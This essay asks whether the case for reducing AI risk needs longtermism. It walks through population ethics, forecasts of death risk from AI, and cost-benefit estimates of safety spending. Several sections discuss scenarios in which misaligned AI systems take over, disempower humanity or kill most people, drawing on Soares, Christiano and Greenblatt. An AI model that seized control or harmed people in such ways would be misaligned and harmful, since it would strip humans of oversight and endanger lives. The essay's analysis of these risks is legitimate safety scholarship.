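# Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on longtermism?

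## What would it mean for the case to need future people?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers fear that such systems could kill everyone, or could gain lasting control over the world against human wishes (an AI takeover). Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. People who take the danger seriously want governments and donors to fund more safety research, and some of them want laws that slow the development of the most powerful systems or ban them.

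Much of the philosophical writing behind these demands appeals to people who do not exist yet. Thousands of generations may follow if humanity survives, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. This is a longtermist argument. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". Many people do not share that priority. A voter may care about living strangers on other continents but feel nothing for people in the year 30,000, who may never exist. Whether the case for reducing AI risk holds for such voters matters in practice as well as in philosophy, because democratic governments need their consent.

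### The argument, premise by premise

The longtermist argument about AI has four premises:

1. The future could hold a very large number of good lives.
2. It would be an overwhelming moral loss if those lives never came about.
3. AI could cause that loss, through extinction or through a permanent loss of human control.
4. People alive now can lower the chance of this at a reasonable cost.

It follows that people alive now should do far more to lower it.

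Only the first two premises are about future people. The claim about numbers is a forecast. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses deliberately cautious figures for it. It assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. Over those ten million centuries there would be 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and a 0.1% chance of that gives an expected 100 trillion, over 10,000 times the number of people alive today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) allows for settlement of other planets and for conscious digital minds, and puts any reasonable estimate of the expected number at 10<sup>24</sup> or more.

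The claim about loss is a moral one, and Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, identify it as the premise that many people reject. Accepting it means thinking that a world with more good lives is better, other things equal, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Even a mild preference for the near future greatly weakens the claim. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill show that if the population is constant and well-being loses 1% of its weight each year, the first hundred years outweigh the entire infinite future after them.

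The remaining premises are claims about AI and about what money can do, and assessing them requires no view on future generations. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, well below the 1–10% that they report as typical of expert judgment. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. Together, these figures imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. With 100 trillion lives at stake, their most restricted estimate of the future's size, $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives. That is 4,000 times the 0.025 lives that $100 saves when it buys mosquito nets in malarial regions.

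### Longtermism weak and strong

The definition from *Essays on Longtermism* describes the weaker form of the view. According to William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism, longtermists think the interests of future generations should be *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermists think they should be *the* key moral priority. Someone who gives future generations real but limited weight can accept the weaker form.

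Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism more precisely, as the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts, say, a hundred years from now. This claim is about which outcomes are better. They also defend a claim about duty, that people ought to choose such options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and doing so violates no serious moral constraint.

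### Whose interests count

The premise about loss is part of an older disagreement in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. On an impersonal view, a future with more good lives is better even if nobody is harmed by not being born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Greaves and colleagues, adapting a phrase of the philosopher Jan Narveson, describe this view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Extinction that kills eight billion people is still terrible on this view, but the absence of everyone who would have come later doesn't make it worse.

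We can divide people into three groups. The first is people alive today, such as a nurse in Lagos, a retired miner in Poland and a baby born this morning. The second is people who don't count as alive today in this sense but will almost certainly be born whatever a parliament decides about AI this week, such as a child whose mother is eight months pregnant. The third is merely possible people, such as that child's great-great-grandchildren, who will exist only if humanity lasts long enough and a long series of people happen to meet and have children when they do.

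The middle group is smaller than it looks. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, so different policies lead to different people being born. Children already conceived are an exception. A law on AI passed this year would, within a few decades, change the identity of nearly everyone being born, and from then on almost the whole future population would be merely possible people.

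This exposes person-affecting views to what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If a policy ruins the climate for people in 2200 who would not have existed without it, it is hard to say whom the policy has harmed. Thornley, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, uses such cases to argue against every possible version of the view. Others keep the view and look for a version that avoids the problem.

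Not all longtermists need the impersonal view. AI could leave a large population living under bad conditions, for instance if an authoritarian ruler used it to hold power indefinitely. According to Thornley's summary of the strong longtermism paper, the case for strong longtermism survives on a person-affecting view because work on AI can lower the chance that the far future contains a great many bad lives. But the people who would live those lives do not exist yet either, and their identity is still open, so a reader who counts only people alive today has to set this argument aside along with the one about extinction.

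### The deletion test

We can test whether a conclusion needs future people by removing the premise about them and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. Here, that means giving no weight to merely possible people, while keeping every factual claim about AI and the ordinary moral belief that it is bad for living people to die or lose control of their lives. Longtermists don't need to state that belief in their argument, because they think the future matters far more than these harms, but nobody in this dispute denies it.

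"People alive today" means everyone who now exists, of any age and in any country. Most person-affecting views also count children who are certain to be born, so this narrower definition makes the test harder to pass. If a measure to prevent catastrophe is worthwhile when only people alive today count, it will normally still be worthwhile when later generations count too, unless one expects their lives to be bad on balance. Passing or failing the test doesn't show whether longtermism is true. A convinced longtermist may still want to know which policies they can defend to people who aren't longtermists.

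An AI example from Greaves and colleagues illustrates the test. They suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%. With 100 trillion expected future people, that reduction would be worth a billion lives, or one per pound, so a gift of £10,000 would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best charities for people in the near term save about four lives with £10,000.

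If we count only the eight billion people alive today, and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, the same 0.001% is worth 80,000 lives. Saving each life then costs £12,500, so the gift of £10,000 saves 0.8 of a life. This turns the advantage of 2,500 to one into a disadvantage of five to one.

That result depends heavily on the 0.001%, which is assumed rather than measured. If £1 billion could lower the risk by 0.005%, giving it to AI safety would do as much good as giving it to the best charities, and if it could lower the risk by 0.05%, it would do ten times as much. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore needs a more precise estimate than a longtermist, for whom almost any value would favour AI safety.

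### Three conclusions

"The case for reducing AI risk" covers at least three conclusions, and some could be true without the others. One is that governments should spend more on AI safety. Another is that reducing AI risk deserves priority over other good causes. A third is that states may restrict or delay AI development by coercion, meaning rules backed by penalties or force, such as a licence requirement, a moratorium or an enforced treaty.

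Public spending is justified if the benefit to citizens exceeds the cost. Showing that a cause should be a priority is much harder, because the money must do more good there than it would anywhere else. A commenter under the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) compared these two thresholds for a cut of one percentage point in existential risk. The cut would pass a government's cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the country's own citizens, at any cost below $16.5 trillion. To save lives more cheaply than the top recommendations of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, it would have to cost less than $234 billion, about a seventieth as much, even if everyone alive is counted. A government would therefore have good reason to fund a programme that achieved the cut for $1 trillion, but a donor could save more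 lives with the same money by following GiveWell's recommendations.

Coercion raises separate difficulties. Research grants cost the living some tax. A moratorium could harm them much more, because it also delays whatever good the technology would have done, and some of those who would have benefited will die while they wait. Even if a coercive policy does more good than harm, that may not be enough to justify it, because a state that forbids people to build something, or punishes them for doing so, owes them a justification that a state handing out grants does not.

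Coercion may not always be the hardest of the three to defend. States punish drunk driving because it endangers other people, and few people think they must first show that traffic police save more lives per pound than mosquito nets do. If building a dangerous AI system is similar, a ban might be legitimate even if a donor would do more good by giving to malaria charities.

### How the dispute arose

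The question predates the current alarm about AI. In 2003, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should put safety before speed in developing advanced technology and settling space. The local supercluster of galaxies contains some 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and if each could support ten billion humans, every second of delay in settling them forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Reducing existential risk still matters more on this view, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

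The same paper has a short section on what happens if only existing people and those who will come to exist matter, and most of the later dispute is already there. Suppose that nobody now living will survive to enjoy the technology. Sudden extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. Bostrom put this in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. Suppose instead that there is even a 1% chance that some of the living will survive that long, perhaps because medicine learns to halt ageing. They could then gain enormously, and they could lose the gain in two ways, by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology comes. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance one risk against the other, and Bostrom thought this should lead to an emphasis on speed.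 (Bostrom returned to the trade-off in 2026.)

The longtermists Greaves and MacAskill accepted part of this in 2019. They wrote that reducing extinction risk may beat the best short-term options only on a "totalist" view, which values an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being.

By 2022, large charitable funds were using the word "longtermism" in their names and mission statements, and some people who worried about AI thought the word was unhelpful. Scott Alexander's *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for reducing AI risk need not begin with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000. It cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. For anyone under about 50, Alexander wrote, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you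 know".

Alexander accepted that longtermists and people who count only the living can make different choices, and gave an example. Suppose the options are lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain, or a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the living will be indifferent, while a longtermist will much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander thought such choices hardly ever come up. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 present lives, which a good charity could save for about $30 million, and Alexander expected $30 million spent on existential risk to achieve much more than that. This estimate is bolder than it may seem, because Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure is $100 million for each one-in-a-million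 cut in risk, about three times what the charity would need to save as many present lives. Whether a donor needs longtermism to favor reducing existential risk depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

In July 2022 a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain combined Cotra's dates with another researcher's estimate of the danger and put his own chance of dying from AI within 30 years at 3.7%, against 5.3% for all natural causes. By his estimate, if he died young, AI would be the most likely single cause. He thought it was misleading to call AI safety a longtermist cause. One reader replied that few 23-year-olds die of anything in the next 30 years, so a large share of that small total proves little. The writer largely agreed and said he had wanted to make the danger vivid. Another post, *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024), gave similar advice on the ground that people barely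 care about what may happen even twenty years from now.

Others approached the question through economics, as Shulman and Thornley did, or through the reasons living people have to want humanity to continue after them, as the philosopher Samuel Scheffler did.

MacAskill replied to Alexander on the forum. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he doubted that longtermists and their critics would keep wanting the same things, and he thought it risky to persuade people with a reason other than one's own. Someone who has learned from the campaign how powerful AI will be, but who cares only about the present generation, may notice how much that generation stands to gain, which MacAskill called "a digital immortality of bliss". If they think the risk is small by comparison, it makes sense for them to build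 AI faster. MacAskill added that this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

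## How much of the danger falls on people alive today?

Someone who cares only about the present generation will want to know how likely AI is to kill people alive today. An average person's chance of dying from AI is the chance that dangerously capable AI arrives in their lifetime, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe and by the share of people who die in that catastrophe.

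### One person's risk over ten years

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times their cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The same experts gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it happens before 2100. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 60% by 2065, when someone now aged 40 will be 79.

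Suppose AI able to take over the world has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of taking over. Suppose also that a takeover would kill half of humanity. The chance of a takeover is then 20% × 10% = 2%, and one person's risk of dying this way over the decade is half of that, or 1%. Among eight billion people, that comes to 80 million expected deaths. This figure averages a 98% chance that no takeover happens with a 2% chance that one kills four billion people.

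All three inputs are open to dispute, and because they are multiplied together, differences in each one compound. Estimates of 50%, 30% and 90% give a personal risk of 13.5%. Estimates of 5%, 1% and 25% give a risk of one in 8,000, about a thousand times lower.

Shulman and Thornley reached a similar result from older figures. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these make about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The population will be at most nine billion, so they multiply by 5/9 and get about a 1% chance that any given American will die in such a catastrophe during the decade. On the same assumptions,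 AI alone accounts for 0.58%. Other causes will kill 6.45% of Americans over the same ten years. The calculation assumes that every existential catastrophe from AI kills five billion people. Ord's 10% also includes futures in which people live on without control of their world, so the method may overstate the deaths.

### What insiders, forecasters and researchers expect

Some of the highest recent estimates come from people at AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes his post. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that may soon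 improve itself. Extinction would kill everyone, so if his estimate is right, the average American is more likely to die from AI by 2036 than from everything else combined.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That could include many outcomes that most people survive.

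Forecasting panels give lower numbers. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked about a world where AI in 2030 is still merely a capable assistant and about one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

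| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

One person's risk is lower than these figures, because such a catastrophe could kill little more than 10% of people. In the rapid-progress scenario, a person's chance of dying in one by 2050 is between 0.5% and 5%. We also can't simply average the two rows. The panel's first report seemed to give rapid progress by 2030 a probability of 23%, but this was the share of panelists whom the average expert expected to describe the world of 2030 that way (see the correction discussed under *Introducing LEAP*).

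Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give similar estimates. In March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. These answers don't isolate the risk of death, because a respondent who expects everyone to survive under AI rule could also answer 5%. The team repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

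### How far to trust the numbers

The 1,321 researchers who answered that question disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of their answers ranging from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. This adds little independent evidence, because the models had probably learned the figure from published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters.

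Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Of these respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the general question. The share should have been lower, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. This gap is small and may be due to chance. But in a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million when the question included examples of unlikely events and their odds.

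The choice of respondents can matter as much. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. People who attend an evening about AI risk are likely to be worried already, and these people also chose from ranges instead of writing a number. Selection can have the opposite effect among AI researchers. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), many of them know little about the core concepts of AI safety.

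Published lists of "p(doom)", the probability of disaster from AI, often mix estimates of different disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes such a list and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20%, with 11 points from AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars and terrorism. Someone who counts only people alive today should care about those wars too, but the worked example above leaves them out.

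In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Past accuracy could help us decide which estimate to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of the tournament's short-range forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, while experts had given 8.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about existential risk than others. The record therefore suggests that AGI may come sooner than forecasters expect, but it doesn't show how dangerous AGI will be.

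No single estimate deserves much confidence. The worked example's 1% is well below Hubinger's figure and well above the panel's forecast for slow progress. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also uses 1% as a baseline for the next decade or so. A conclusion that holds only at 10%, or only below 0.1%, rests on a contested forecast.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

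AI systems could gain lasting control of the world and leave most people alive, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think they would kill everyone (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025). Soares gave the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could use the energy in plants and animals, and if it enclosed the sun to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze. There is far more energy elsewhere in the universe, but the AI could take that and still take what people need to live. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, because people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival.

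Soares was partly replying to Katja Grace, who led the researcher survey and had suggested in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that AI might trade with people. Grace argued that humans don't trade with ants largely because they can't talk to them, and that AI would not have that problem with humans. Soares thought trade would last only until the AI could take people apart and turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

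Christiano answered that billions of deaths were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion by perhaps a month, and sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on things they barely care about. An AI with even a very weak preference for human survival might therefore let people live. Christiano was more worried about AI systems fighting each other, since none of them could accept even a few days' delay, and about weak AI systems that could not be sure of winning without killing people.

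The two sides disagree mainly about whether a misaligned AI would still care slightly about humans. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely, and that even an AI that cared about something like humans might replace them with an imitation it liked better. Christiano expects minds to form messy preferences, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI won't care at all. Nobody has been able to test either view on a system that had the power to choose.

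In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that after a takeover there is an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care slightly themselves or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He estimates a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough, for example because competing AI systems are racing to expand, which leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI that doesn't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

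The takeover itself could also be violent. If expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, Greenblatt expects the fighting, or killings meant to secure power, to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance that the AI causes extinction because it actively wants to kill people. His overall estimate is a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to about half of all people. His estimates of deaths include people whose minds are altered so radically, without their consent, that they become different people.

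A reader replied that the chance of AI caring even a little was no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. If the reader is right, a takeover would kill nearly everyone. Greenblatt thinks such disagreements shouldn't change what most people do about AI, even if one person expects 25% of humanity to die in a takeover and another expects 90%. A longtermist can easily accept this, because humanity loses control of its future in both cases. For someone who counts only people alive today, the second takeover is 3.6 times as deadly as the first. That is a large difference, but people disagree by much more about how likely a takeover is.

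One participant in the discussion with Soares objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is almost certain would mislead them if the speaker's real concern was the galaxies. Soares replied that he did expect people to die, but acknowledged he had not thought much about the alternatives because he was mostly focused on "making the future of the physical universe wonderful". Christiano still distinguished losing control from mass death in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. Axios reported that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust, and that if they do lose control, "most people could die".

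### Alive but powerless

People who survive an AI takeover could still lose a great deal. Greenblatt suggests that an AI using as few resources as possible to spare them might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving the Earth would take more resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AI has, and an AI that was only slightly more generous could make every survivor richer than anyone is now.

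Rich survivors would still depend on the AI's goodwill. Human dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey them. An AI with machines to do this work would not need them, and people could do nothing if it began to treat them worse. Someone who already lives under a dictatorship has less political power to lose than a citizen of a democracy, but would lose any realistic hope of gaining it.

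People could also lose control without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their description of many social systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". If companies no longer need human workers and states no longer need human taxpayers or soldiers, both have less reason to look after people. AI could also help some humans dominate others. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

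We can add such losses to the worked example by treating each as a fraction of a death. The chance of a takeover was 2%, and half of humanity survived it. If permanent powerlessness is a quarter as bad as death, it adds 0.25 percentage points to the 1% risk of dying. If it is as bad as death, the total is 2%. The total can exceed 2% only if some survivors suffer a fate worse than death, which Greenblatt considers possible.

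### Why the date matters

People alive today will age and die whatever happens with AI, so they would lose less in a later catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, so more than 95% of the present population would still be alive if a catastrophe came in five years. If it came in 80 years, even today's newborns would be 80. Jones accounts for this in the case of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, who would lose only 30 of those years if the catastrophe came in ten years.

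Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction over the next hundred years. If all of that risk comes five years from now, a 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 has a 10% chance of losing 35 years, an expected loss of 3.5 years. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, only a 4% chance falls within those 40 years, and extinction in that period would take 20 years from them on average, so the expected loss is 0.8 years. A longtermist would see little difference between the two cases, because extinction in either would prevent nearly all future lives.

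Younger people stand to lose more years of life. If the whole risk comes in five years, a ten-year-old with 70 years left loses 6.5 expected years, while a 75-year-old with ten years left loses half a year.

Shulman and Thornley's assumption that the risk is the same in each decade is therefore important. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than ten years away, which would make their figure too high for the coming decade. Much of the danger could still come during the lifetimes of people now in their twenties, but much less of it during their grandparents' lifetimes.

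An early takeover may also be deadlier. Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AI systems to kill more people, because such systems would find it harder to secure power without doing so. If AI systems take over in the early 2030s, when nearly everyone now living will still be alive, and are barely strong enough to do it, they may kill a larger share of humanity than much stronger systems would in 2070.

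## Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis justify spending far more on AI safety?

Governments often decide how much to spend on making their citizens slightly less likely to die, such as when they set the legal limit for a pollutant or choose where to put crash barriers. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with the monetary value of its benefits to citizens. If AI gives each citizen roughly a 1% chance of dying within ten years, we can use the same method to estimate what reducing that risk is worth, without counting people who don't exist yet.

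### The price of a small risk

Economists put a money value on safety by finding out what people will pay for a little more of it. They can ask people directly, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or at how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk. It doesn't measure what someone would pay to escape certain death, since nobody can pay more than they have.

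The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount future benefits, usually by 2% to 7% per year.

Richard Posner, an American judge, applied this kind of reasoning to extreme risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and Jason Matheny applied it to extinction in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). Jones credits both with arguing that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such risks. But someone who counts only people alive today can't adopt Matheny's version unchanged. Shulman and Thornley cite it as an example of estimating cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then applying the thresholds that governments use for ordinary spending. They think a government that funded everything passing this test would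 spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out from the start. They list measures that the US government could take against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety and governance. Ten years of all this would cost less than $400 billion. They then calculate the benefit as follows:

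1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. At least 5/9 of people die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays at once, but the risk may not fall until the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years means dividing by 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.

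The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. Some of the benefit goes to children born before 2035, but about 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package still passes a cost-benefit test even counting only them.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a life and the highest discount rate, and they think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more likely than one of 0.1. If the cut is 0.5 points, a life is valued at the Department's main figure of $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. They also leave out smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent, and everyone outside the United States. A cut of 0.1 percentage points prevents five million expected deaths worldwide, fewer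 than 4% of them American.

Valuing years of healthy life instead of whole lives, as health economists often do, makes the result much closer. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion. If about 80% of that goes to Americans alive today, their share is $330 billion, less than the $400 billion the package might cost. The package would then need to lower the risk by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost.

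### AI safety on its own

Very little of the package's cost is for AI. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up generously. Biodefence accounts for $176.4 billion and the pathogen-monitoring network for $122.4 billion. AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion", about 3% of the itemised total. The package could therefore be a good buy even if the AI work achieved nothing. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the 0.1 percentage points comes from that work.

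We can still calculate the AI work's break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in the risk of catastrophe that would make it worth its cost. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans alive today, so a $10 billion programme has to achieve 10/517 of that cut. This is 0.0019 percentage points, or about 1 in 52,000. If we also count Americans born before 2035, the 0.1-point cut is worth $646 billion and the break-even figure is about 1 in 65,000.

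Ord's estimate of the risk from AI works out at about 1.05% per decade. A $10 billion programme would break even if it eliminated just 1/540 of that risk, or about 1/54 (just under 2%) if the true risk is a tenth as large. Valuing healthy years at $100,000 each raises the absolute risk reduction needed to break even to about 1 in 33,000, while using the less cautious value of life and discount rate lowers it to about 1 in 130,000.

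Spending $10 billion on research and governance work would cost about $30 for each American, spread over ten years. Someone who rejects this spending must think the risk is far below 1%, or that the work would have almost no effect on it. Both positions are possible, but neither follows from giving future people no weight.

### How much is 1% worth?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much we should spend on reducing AI risk. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. A 1% risk of dying from AI is about three times as large. If we value a life at $10 million, eliminating that risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000).

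What people would pay to be rid of a risk is not yet a reason to spend the money, because the spending might not work. In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. Spending on safety lowers the chance that everyone dies at the end of the period. The person should keep adding to it until the last dollar does as much good as a dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this happens when

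*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999% or lower. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so on this rough calculation it could be optimal to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

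The full model replaces the 0.01 with a curve. In its baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3%, and if only a fifth of the risk can be eliminated, it is 5.9%.

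Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could eliminate ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to lower it. With the baseline inputs, no spending is worthwhile if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

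Counting future people raises the best budget considerably. Jones adds one future generation, the same size as the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. The baseline budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across the simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%. Spending nothing is now best in only 15% of runs. Longtermism would go much further and count thousands of future generations.

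### A problem with the 15.8%

The baseline budget would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test that uses Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per person. At Jones's $10 million per life, eliminating the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, but this budget eliminates only a third of it, which is worth about $33,000. Even measured in lost consumption, at $56,000 a year, the cost is $88,000.

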